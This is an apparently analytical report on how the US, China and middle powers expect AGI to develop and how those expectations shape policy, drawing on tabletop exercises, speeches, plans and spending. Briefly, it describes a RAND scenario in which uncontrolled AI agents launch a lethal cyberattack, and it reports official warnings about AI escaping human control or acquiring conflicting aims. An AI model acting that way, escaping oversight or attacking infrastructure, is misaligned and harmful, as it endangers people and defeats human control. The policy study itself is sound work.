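
Exercises put people under more pressure than a questionnaire does. RAND, the American research institute, has run a series called Infinite Potential. According to RAND's Girven, it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* gives a later total of hundreds of simulations, some with international partners. In a typical run, 10 to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis that develops halfway through, often playing the president's senior security advisers.

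*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario that bears on racing and cooperation. Players learned that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American company told them it had reached what it considered AGI and asked for government support.

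The players' advice depended on what they believed about AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hinder China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

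The players therefore divided much as the dominance and extinction doctrines predict. Everyone heard the same 12-month target, so the announced date cannot explain the division. Players did disagree about how much time they had to respond, depending on what each meant by AGI. Loose definitions make surveys hard to compare, and they can also change the advice a president receives.

This exercise comes closer than the surveys to linking beliefs about AI with strategy, but it does not show that the beliefs came first. A player who already distrusted China may have adopted whichever view of AGI justified a hard line. Predd and colleagues summarise the reasoning without saying how many players took each side. Players in the same room also influence one another, so the six runs are closer to six independent observations than to sixty or more. A simple improvement would be to tell half of the groups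 that a Chinese programme is due in 12 months and the other half that it is due in ten years.

In another scenario, players treated China as an enemy or a partner depending on whom they blamed for an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of the scenario, which began with a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents spreading around the world.

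Players said that if China had launched the attack, it was an act of war and the United States should pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that preferably included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China while seeking its close cooperation. Two governments could therefore agree on every forecast about AI and still fail to cooperate in a crisis because they blamed different culprits. Players also identified measures that made sense in every case, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure.

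Of the 50 players in the four runs, only 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run consisted entirely of current or former officials. The scenario was set only 12 to 18 months in the future, so players who doubted that such AI would arrive soon had to put that doubt aside. Exercises like this can show what people would do if they held a belief, but they provide little evidence of how many officials hold it.

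China's decisions are harder to simulate. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, a crisis exercise about Chinese AGI, some participants played China and others played American agencies such as the CIA. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, a cyber exercise in July 2026, members of two congressional committees played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Neither method can show what officials in Beijing would choose, especially if their private expectations about AGI differ from their published doctrine.

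### Players from other countries

In May 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations and RAND ran an AI exercise for 33 people from 19 foreign policy institutes in 18 countries (Council on Foreign Relations, *Council of Councils Fifteenth Annual Conference*, 2026). Two groups received a briefing on a possible geopolitical conflict involving frontier AI. One concluded that competition was central but not enough without some route to shared norms. The other doubted that nuclear non-proliferation was a good model for AGI, and called for new institutions and emergency communication between governments. Both worried about large-scale job losses. The published account does not link these views to particular countries, so it cannot show whether participants from American allies preferred different strategies from the others.

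Serving officials have taken part in exercises elsewhere. In spring 2025 Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise that led to *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes separate sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as a cabinet. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute.

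In the exercise, the officials learned that criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, to launch cyberattacks on a large scale. Their own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. A competitor then released an equally capable model with open weights and few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer could no longer contain the problem. The officials debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They also wanted international arrangements that could take effect quickly, because negotiating during the crisis was too slow.

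Acting against the national model's developer would have meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic asset that the state had paid for. The officials also had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's possibly biased account. A government that builds its own AI to escape dependence on foreign companies may therefore come to depend on a domestic company for its understanding of what AI can do. To avoid this, the officials wanted the state to have its own technical experts and to use public funding and contracts to make developers disclose more.

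## What Washington and Beijing appear to expect

American and Chinese leaders' expectations about AI affect what they will offer middle powers and demand from them. The leaders' plans, orders and speeches are the most direct public evidence of those expectations. But leaders also use these texts to persuade voters, companies and foreign governments, so a dramatic phrase may be chosen more for its effect on the audience than to describe what they expect.

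### From "dominance" to "super intelligence"

The three pillars of President Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan were faster innovation, more American infrastructure and leadership in AI diplomacy, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on AI in national security. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute quotes the plan's aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a Stanford collection of expert comments on China's latest five-year plan. A country could pursue that aim without expecting AGI. The plan also called for competitive American open models for their "geostrategic value". Officials who expected superintelligence within a few years would probably hesitate to let anyone download the models leading to it, so this looks more like a plan for winning users.

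Some officials openly doubted that AGI was close. In August 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong, because no leading model was pulling away from the others. A month later Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who research AI governance, wrote in The Wire China that the administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor.

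The language became grander in November 2025, when Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an order that called the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" (Federal Register, 2025). The order sets up a platform that uses federal scientific data to train models and build AI agents, which will test hypotheses and automate research. Its stated purpose is scientific discovery rather than building AGI.

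On 22 September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that AI would be "bigger than the industrial revolution" and that he would encourage it rather than rein it in. He likened warnings that AI would kill everyone to the "hoax" of climate change. He also said American documents would now call the technology "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, notes that he had been pushing a new name amid protests over data centres and worries about jobs.

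The executive order that followed a week later applied the name "super intelligence" to whatever American law already defines as AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). That definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, so it includes software that recommends films. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. So far the name is mostly evidence of how officials want to sell the technology. It would become evidence of what they expect if Kratsios proposed a definition that required superhuman abilities.

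Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The choice of Clayton suggests that Trump sees AI partly as a security matter. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) points out that Trump did not say what powers the force would have.

Trump's tone on risk changed in November. The day after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and said of superintelligence that "it may be too super". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) found little further detail in China's record of the meeting. Two weeks later, on 4 December, Trump was talking about winning again. According to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026), he called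 the microchip the most powerful weapon in the world and said victory would go to whoever first achieved superiority in AI.

These statements are mostly about AI's impact, with very little about timing. In IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026), from July, Trump ranked AI above the internet in long-term importance, and by September he ranked it above the Industrial Revolution. His talk of winning also implies that the leader will keep an advantage that others cannot easily copy. But within two months he went from ridiculing the dangers to talking about guardrails, and none of these remarks includes a date for AGI, so they don't establish that he believes superintelligence is imminent.

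### How far American policy follows

Sullivan and Feldman's framework implies that Washington would guard its chips and models if it expected superintelligence that rivals could not easily copy, and would sell them widely if it expected more limited AI; so far it has done some of both.

The Biden administration restricted chip exports to China and wrote a "diffusion rule" limiting other countries' access to American AI technology. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke cite reports that it did so partly to secure a lead in AGI. Under Trump, the emphasis moved towards keeping American chips, models and cloud services dominant worldwide. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. In an order the same month, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he wrote that AI leadership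 would promote American "dominance across many domains". Selling such chips to a rival makes sense if the aim is revenue and keeping Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers, but it is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to reach AGI will overpower the rest.

But export restrictions don't prove a belief in AGI either. An official who expects only steady progress could still want to deny China chips for missile guidance or surveillance.

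The executive order of June 2026 on frontier models is similarly ambiguous. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump attributed America's lead to its talent and its refusal to over-regulate. The Washington Times (2026) reports that companies may voluntarily give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, and that the order forbids reading this as a licensing requirement. Officials were evidently worried about one dangerous capability, but not enough to give themselves the power to stop a release, which someone who feared losing control of superintelligence would want.

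The American-led coalition is also consistent with both views. Washington could want its partners to avoid rival initiatives because it is guarding a technology it considers decisive, or because it wants those partners as customers.

In Brookings' podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), recorded in June, R. David Edelman, who worked on technology policy in the Obama White House, argued that competition with China is a simple and effective way to justify most American policy after the fact, but not the main motive behind it. The host, Ryan Hass, noted that the administration often uses the race to explain its drive for more energy and fewer rules on AI companies. If they are right, officials would keep talking about a race even if their forecasts changed, because they would still want these policies.

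This makes it hard for a middle power to judge what American offers are worth, because US officials would have a reason to limit other countries' access to AI if they came to believe their own talk of it as a decisive weapon.

### One Chinese phrase with two meanings

Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders expect AGI, and part of the dispute is about translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), in which *tongyong* can mean "general" or "general-purpose". In English, AGI suggests a machine that matches human intelligence. The Chinese term can mean that too, but it can also mean a system that handles many tasks, such as a chatbot, rather than one built only to recognise faces.

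The Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, used the term in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. A couple of months later, an article in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, referred to that meeting, distinguished specialised from general-purpose AI, and described the latter as in its "early stages". In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk set out the dispute as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. It treats the article as a sign that the leadership meant the milder sense, general-purpose AI, because Party media often clarify major announcements in this way. The believer replies that everyone discussing the subject in 2023 had human-level AI in mind, so the leaders must at least have considered it.

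The term returned in the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, which sets China's priorities to 2030. The plan includes a call for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", as translated in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). According to that newsletter, the term had not appeared in a major national policy document since the 2023 meeting. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology policy, translates the same passage in the DigiChina collection as exploring pathways toward "general-purpose AI". Both translations are defensible, and "exploring pathways" does not bind anyone to a date or a method.

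Chorzempa finds 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in its predecessor, while *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* counts 30, presumably because the two counted different things. By either count, AI has become far more important to Chinese planners since 2021, but this doesn't show that they expect AGI.

### The case that Beijing wants adoption

The strongest evidence for this reading is the "AI+" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The plan calls for AI across science, industry, consumer services and government, and does not name AGI. Its main targets are for new AI devices, agents and other applications to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Because both targets measure use, officials could meet them with models no better than today's.

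The annual plans show the same priorities. Premier Li Qiang's Government Work Report for 2026 promotes AI agents and open-source models but omits AGI. Costigan infers that AGI merited a place in the five-year plan but was not urgent enough for the one-year plan. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes Chinese officials as preoccupied with spreading AI through the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Kyle Chan of Brookings calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders expect AI to transform the economy but do not organise policy around human-level machines. On this view, they hold a strong impact belief with a long or undecided timeline.

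No one has identified a central AGI project in China. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round, but grouped it with the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces, and asked for data centres with only 1,024 AI processors by 2025. American companies were then building clusters of about 100,000. ChinaTalk's sceptic argues that China lacked conviction more than chips, because it acquired more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of that size, but scattered them among many smaller sites where they often stood idle.

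Spending figures from the same period support the same conclusion. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years, or $28 billion a year, to cover robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials as well as models. The American Stargate project alone aimed to spend $100 billion a year. But a government can expect AGI and still be unable to afford a comparable programme, so low spending is better evidence of what a government can afford than of what it expects.

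### The case that AGI is already a goal

Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) that China's leaders are pursuing both AI adoption and AGI. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy now, while frontier research could give the state a general intelligence that no foreign power controls.

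Johnson traces the idea back to the 2017 AI development plan, which listed theories of general AI among its research goals. Local governments then went further than the central government. Beijing's municipal government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI" in 2023. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan. In April 2025, Shanghai divided AGI into subfields such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence, and Xi urged the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI.

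This evidence shows persistent official interest in AGI, enough to rule out the claim that Chinese planners ignore it. It is weaker evidence that they consider AGI urgent. Johnson treats agents, foundation models and "frontier" research as signs of AGI ambitions even where officials do not use the term, so almost any policy on advanced AI would support the thesis. The local plans also devote much of their detail to uses such as medicine, finance and city management.

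Company leaders are much blunter. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said "Our destination is AGI", and Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Baidu's Robin Li disagreed, saying that the best AI was still far from AGI and that nobody knew how to get there. By late 2026, according to jacquesthibs, lab leaders were openly discussing AI that improves itself. Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called the general idea "very plain".

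Chinese laboratories have also produced models that can support such ambitions. A 2026 article in The Wire China argues that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 shocked only those who thought Beijing's interest in economic uses meant it had no interest in the frontier. The models show that Chinese companies are competing near the frontier, but they don't show when Xi expects AGI, just as a new OpenAI model doesn't show when Trump expects it.

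At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and warned of "loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, calls the warning his first known reference to such a risk from AI in particular. She cautions that "control" has several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control and reliance on domestic technology.

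On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, went further, warning that AI might undergo an "intelligence explosion", acquire aims that conflict with what people want from it, and endanger humanity's existence. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, jacquesthibs reports. The translation is uncertain, since some Chinese readers understand "intelligence explosion" as a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article does not call for slowing down, and may represent only the journal's view.

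A warning about runaway AI is some evidence that its author thinks very powerful AI is possible, but not of how soon the author expects it, because governments also prepare for unlikely disasters. Beijing also has a diplomatic motive for such warnings. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues that Beijing has to engage with other countries' safety concerns if it wants to lead global AI governance.

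### What would change the assessment

The sources differ in what they can reveal and in how much it costs a government to produce them.

| Kind of source | What it can show | Main weakness | What would suggest that Beijing expects AGI soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plans | Priorities that ministries and provinces must follow | Vague wording and recycled phrases | A dated target for AI capability, not just for use |
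| Politburo sessions and speeches | What leaders want officials to take seriously | Outsiders usually see only a summary of Politburo sessions | Xi telling officials that human-level AI is near |
| Budgets and computing | What the state will pay for | Totals combine chips, robots and ordinary software | Huge training clusters reserved for one or two developers |
| Advisers and Party journals | Ideas that may be reaching leaders | The author may have little influence | The same forecast in several authoritative outlets |
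| Company statements and models | What laboratories want to build and can build | Executives need investors and recruits | State funding or secrecy rules for the strongest laboratories |

Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted in DigiChina's *Forum* that the official summary of the Politburo's April 2025 study session mentioned neither AGI nor large language models. The invited expert, Zheng Nanning, was an older specialist in computer vision. Both facts suggest that the leadership was not preoccupied with AGI that month. But the summary was written for the public, as Toner also recognised, and leaders may have discussed more than it reported.

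Some invented numbers show why a costly action should count for more than a phrase. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that Beijing expects AGI within five years. If Beijing does expect it, its planners would have a 90% chance of including a line about exploring pathways to AGI. If it does not, they might still have a 60% chance, because the line is vague and costs nothing. After reading the line, the analyst should believe the claim with probability

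(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.27.

The phrase raised the analyst's belief that Beijing expects AGI soon from 20% to 27%. Now suppose the analyst, again starting from 20%, discovers a central AGI project, which Beijing would have a 50% chance of running if it expected AGI soon and a 2% chance otherwise. The discovery would raise the belief to 86%. If the analyst were sure that no such project existed, the belief would fall only to 11%, and in practice it should fall less because China might hide one. The absence of a project is therefore evidence that Beijing doesn't expect AGI soon, but it is much weaker evidence than a discovery would be for the opposite conclusion.

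In early 2025, ChinaTalk named two developments that could signal a change: the government or major investors centralising resources, and a different tone in public statements. The tone has since changed, but it is harder to judge whether resources are being centralised. The new five-year plan calls for a national computing network and for exploring very large computing clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in the DigiChina collection that the network is meant to send work to underused data centres, so that China gets more from the chips it has. Although the plan sounds like centralisation, the network would help thousands of firms use AI, which is nearly the opposite of giving all the chips to one laboratory.

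On balance, the evidence up to December 2026 suggests that China's leaders expect AI to transform the economy and take AGI seriously as a possibility, but have not organised the state around its early arrival. That last judgement is less certain than it was in 2025.

### How each side reads the other

American debates about slowing AI down often depend on a guess about what China will do. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes the usual argument that the United States should slow down before it loses control of AI, but cannot unless China does, and China won't. Thompson had often heard people in the industry admit that they were not experts on China and then defend American strategy this way.

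If Beijing expects AGI to be distant, it would have little reason to rush and would give up little by accepting a limit on superintelligence. But it might wonder why Washington was so keen to ban something so remote. The Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), cites Chinese experts who believe the American camps for and against a slowdown both aim to contain China. Sputnik had every reason to choose experts hostile to Washington. Still, if Chinese officials think the same way, they will see an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

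Chinese leaders also have to interpret American talk of winning. In DigiChina's comments on the 2025 study session, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society described a growing sense in Beijing that the United States meant to race to AGI, gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it. A speech that Trump's staff wrote to defend data centres at home could strengthen that impression.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to resist regulation and to ask for energy and data. They add that describing AGI as a winner-takes-all race makes international cooperation harder. That description could even create the race. American officials who expect China to race for AGI restrict its access to chips. Chinese leaders conclude that Washington wants to hold their country back, so they fund domestic chips and models. American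 officials then treat those chips and models as proof that China was racing all along, and tighten the restrictions.

There is good evidence for the middle of this chain. Triolo notes that Chinese officials drafted the previous five-year plan before the main American chip controls, and treated AI and semiconductors as parts of ordinary modernisation. The new plan puts much more weight on breaking foreign bottlenecks. There is little evidence that American rhetoric has made Beijing expect AGI sooner, since domestic chips are useful for cars, factories and missiles whatever happens with AGI. In 2017, years before ChatGPT, China also announced its goal of becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, so American talk of AGI cannot have started the wider competition.

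The usual reply is that capability matters more than declared intent. An American defence planner can test Kimi K3 but cannot know what Xi privately expects. A leader's intentions can change quickly, while a good laboratory takes years to build, so it is prudent to prepare for what a rival could do. Sullivan and Feldman's worry that China would start racing "overnight" depends on China already having strong laboratories.

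This is sensible advice for planning defences, but it does not rebut the argument about a self-fulfilling race. Chinese planners can apply the same rule to the United States, which has more computing power and better models. Each side would then prepare for the worst the other could do and see the other's preparations as a threat. A planner who looked only at capability should also be less worried about China than the speeches suggest, because Huawei's chip output lags far behind Nvidia's.

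China's intentions may also change as its capabilities grow. Lu observes that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of the most advanced models as a remote concern while Chinese models lagged, and began to discuss it as those models approached the frontier. Their expectations about AGI could change for the same reason. An American official who relies on a 2025 study of Beijing's beliefs may therefore be relying on views that Beijing held before it saw what its own companies could build.

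## Six middle powers: stated expectations set against choices

Six middle powers have now said and spent enough on AI for their words to be compared with their choices: the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom, the European Union (with France, one of its most reluctant members), South Korea, India and Canada. A match between a government's words and its spending proves little if the government would have made the same choice anyway because of its wealth, energy or an old alliance.

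Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches. A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain until others depend on it, or align fully with American or Chinese AI in return for guaranteed access. It can share money and bargaining power with other countries, as EU members do. Or it can hedge by combining several suppliers' technology and building its own only where dependence would be dangerous, as Japan and Singapore do.

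A country that aligns with one superpower depends on that superpower staying willing and able to supply it. Sharing requires partners who trust each other and can enforce discipline. Hedging requires skilled buyers and may make every supplier suspicious. Chatham House takes no position on which AGI scenario is most likely, and its advice is for the intermediate to long term. A cabinet that expected AGI in 2027 would not have time to follow much of that advice, such as setting up joint research consortiums.

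In the same paper, Chatham House finds that only the United States and China aim to dominate the frontier. Other governments say they want domestic AI for national security, growth, better public services, bargaining power and national values. AGI is therefore mostly missing from the official reasons, though leaders may have expectations that they leave out of published strategies.

### The United Arab Emirates

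In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the UAE's prime minister, announced that AI agents would run half of the government's sectors and services within two years. He wrote on X that AI was "no longer a tool" (The National, 2026). Ministers will be judged partly on how fast they adopt AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, so a minister who doubts the timetable has reason to keep quiet. But the target is for use of AI, like those in China's "AI+" plan, and officials could meet it without AGI.

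The evidence that Emirati leaders expect AGI is second-hand. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* draws on a visit by American scholars in late 2024, which the UAE embassy helped to arrange. A foreign official told two of the scholars that several Emirati leaders were "true believers" in AGI. The official also said that Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and chair of the AI company G42, thinks AI will soon be able to do any human-level job. Sheikh Tahnoun had said nothing about this in public. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) repeats the claim but cites the CSIS paper, so both papers rely on the same anonymous official.

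The UAE's choices are much better documented. In November 2023 G42 sold its stakes in several Chinese technology firms, and G42 says it later scrapped Chinese hardware that had cost up to $2 billion. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and US governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. OpenAI is the anchor tenant, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), and Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are partners.

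In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE became the ninth signatory of Pax Silica in January 2026, Varghese reported in *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*.

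The UAE has committed early, exclusively and at great expense, as a government that expected fast, decisive AI might. "We put all our eggs in one basket", one Emirati strategist told the visiting scholars. But wanting a new industry to replace oil would also have been a reason to do this. In 2017, five years before ChatGPT, the UAE appointed an AI minister and launched its AI strategy for 2031. It wants AI to produce 20% of its non-oil output by 2031, and it has plenty of cash and energy. Even its break with China has a commercial explanation, since it could get American chips only on that condition.

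The break may also be incomplete. G42's Chinese investments reportedly moved to Lunate, another fund that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees, and the state telecoms company e& kept working with Huawei. Liloia (2025) argues in *How the UAE Is Betting Big on AI* that the country wants to be indispensable to both allies and adversaries, which is closer to hedging than to loyalty.

The alliance has also made the country's data centres a target. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces published a video threatening Stargate UAE, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. The Straits Times reports that officials now plan to spread later phases of the campus around the country, put some of it underground and add air defences. Their decision to continue suggests that they value AI highly, though they had already spent a lot of money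 on the site.

### The United Kingdom

On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI development might soon involve "little or no human at all". This would be a tipping point, because AI could then improve itself in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham based this on conversations with AI company leaders and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that the institute itself had warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods. Burnham gave no date, but his is the starkest official statement among the six powers.

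Britain has spent in line with the warning. It set up the institute in 2023 with £100 million and later pledged another £240 million. Negele and colleagues estimate that at least 300 people at the institute and its parent department work on AI policy or tracking where AI is heading. The latest Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI and wants international rules through the proposed Manchester Compact.

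Britain chose its partner before Burnham gave his warning, so the warning cannot explain that choice. Under his predecessor, Britain agreed a £31 billion investment partnership with American technology companies in 2025 and was among the first members of Pax Silica.

Burnham did say that AI was advancing "much faster than anyone expected". Britain is therefore a partial example of the test proposed earlier, in which a government revises its forecast while its allies stay the same. The revision has so far brought more testing, cyber defence and diplomacy, but no change in the American partnership. But a week is far too short to see an alliance change, and a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions gave ministers a separate reason to spend on cyber defence.

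The best rival explanation for Britain's choices is its old alliance with the United States. British governments have relied on American nuclear technology since 1958, and Britain has no frontier AI company of its own to fall back on. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss.

### The European Union and France

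In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a budget conference that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". The Commission now expected this "already next year", meaning 2026. No other leader among the six powers predicted such a large change so soon.

In November 2025 more than 70 researchers signed an open letter, published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, asking her to retract the claim. The Commission had supported the claim with statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, who all profit from high expectations of AI.

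The prediction has held up better than the letter. In 2025, models had already achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though they could not reliably run a small vending-machine business. Progress since then has outpaced most forecasts. But "approaching human reasoning" is a vague standard. The LEAP experts define AGI far more strictly, and their median date for it is still 2050, the date von der Leyen discarded. The complaint about her sources also stands, because a forecast can be correct even if it rests on poor evidence.

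Negele and colleagues, writing for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, examined whether Europe had prepared for AGI, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. They found that Europe was not ready in what its officials knew, what it could build or what it had planned.

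The EU's AI Office began with €46 million, less than half the British institute's funding, and has no mandate for defence or national security. France had grouped several existing bodies into a national institute for AI evaluation, but Germany had no equivalent. European models trailed the leading models by six to twelve months. Europe held about 5% of the world's AI computing power, although the underlying dataset covers only 10–20% of AI supercomputers. Mistral, the leading French developer, had revenue of $30 million in 2024, while OpenAI's had reached an annual rate of $10 billion by June 2025.

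Negele and colleagues take the revenue gap as a sign that a lag of a few months matters a lot, and they expect the gap in capability to widen as AI automates AI research. But OpenAI's fame and huge consumer business may explain much of the revenue gap. Negele and colleagues also warn that premature investment could do as much harm as losing access. They therefore want the Commission to order a study of AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, before it settles on a plan.

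The EU's main commitments fit poorly with von der Leyen's date. It plans €20 billion of investment in AI "gigafactories", large computing centres that will take years to build. These would be sensible preparation for AGI in 2035 but would come too late for 2026. The Commission was also more cautious than its president. Its AI Continent Action Plan suggested only that the next generation of models could be a leap towards AGI.

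The Commission's choice of partners is just as mixed. According to SEMI Europe's *EU Policy Brief* (2026), it presented a package on technological sovereignty on 3 June 2026. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica* describes the package's aim as reducing dependence on foreign suppliers, including American ones. On 25 June the Commission signed the American-led Pax Silica declaration. The EU is also due to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade agreement with Washington, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

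These moves are easier to reconcile than they look because signing required little of the EU. Paulic reported for Agence Europe that the declaration is not legally binding and leaves the EU free to make its own rules. The European Parliament did not debate it beforehand, and the Commission published no impact assessment, according to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026).

Member states disagreed about whether to join. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington. France, which had called the initiative colonisation, and several others raised questions that do not depend on when AGI will arrive: who would govern the initiative, how it related to the G7 and whether it would constrain European export controls and investment screening.

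France has announced plans for €109 billion of investment in AI infrastructure, so its reluctance does not come from thinking AI is unimportant. Its strategy focuses on a few fields with direct benefits, such as healthcare, and Mistral has criticised the "religious" obsession with AGI. French governments distrusted American supply long before AI, and de Gaulle refused American Polaris missiles. This history suggests a simpler explanation for the reluctance than any forecast about AI.

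### South Korea and Canada

South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, has stressed how fast AI is moving without giving a timeline. He told parliament in November 2025 that a country that fell a day behind in the industrial era lost a month, but that in the AI era it would lose a generation. His government had already announced $75 billion of investment in sovereign AI that June. According to Chatham House, the government's lead strategist wanted "full-stack" sovereignty, meaning Korean control of every essential layer of the technology, and an escape from the "neo-imperialism" of the American-Chinese race.

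The centrepiece is a competition to build Korean models. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, and planned to eliminate them in stages until two remained. It asked for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. This target is better evidence of official expectations than Lee's speech. It makes more sense if the government expected AI to spread quickly through factories and offices than if it expected the first country with superintelligence to overpower the rest, because in that case finishing slightly behind would be little comfort.

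South Korea also joined Pax Silica at the start, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply it with more than 260,000 processors, so "full-stack" remains an aspiration. The best alternative explanation for the model programme is industrial policy, perhaps with some lobbying. Lee's first senior secretary for AI, Ha Jung-woo, came from Naver. But the ministry eliminated Naver's team in the first round, in January 2026, which it would be unlikely to have done if Naver had controlled the programme.

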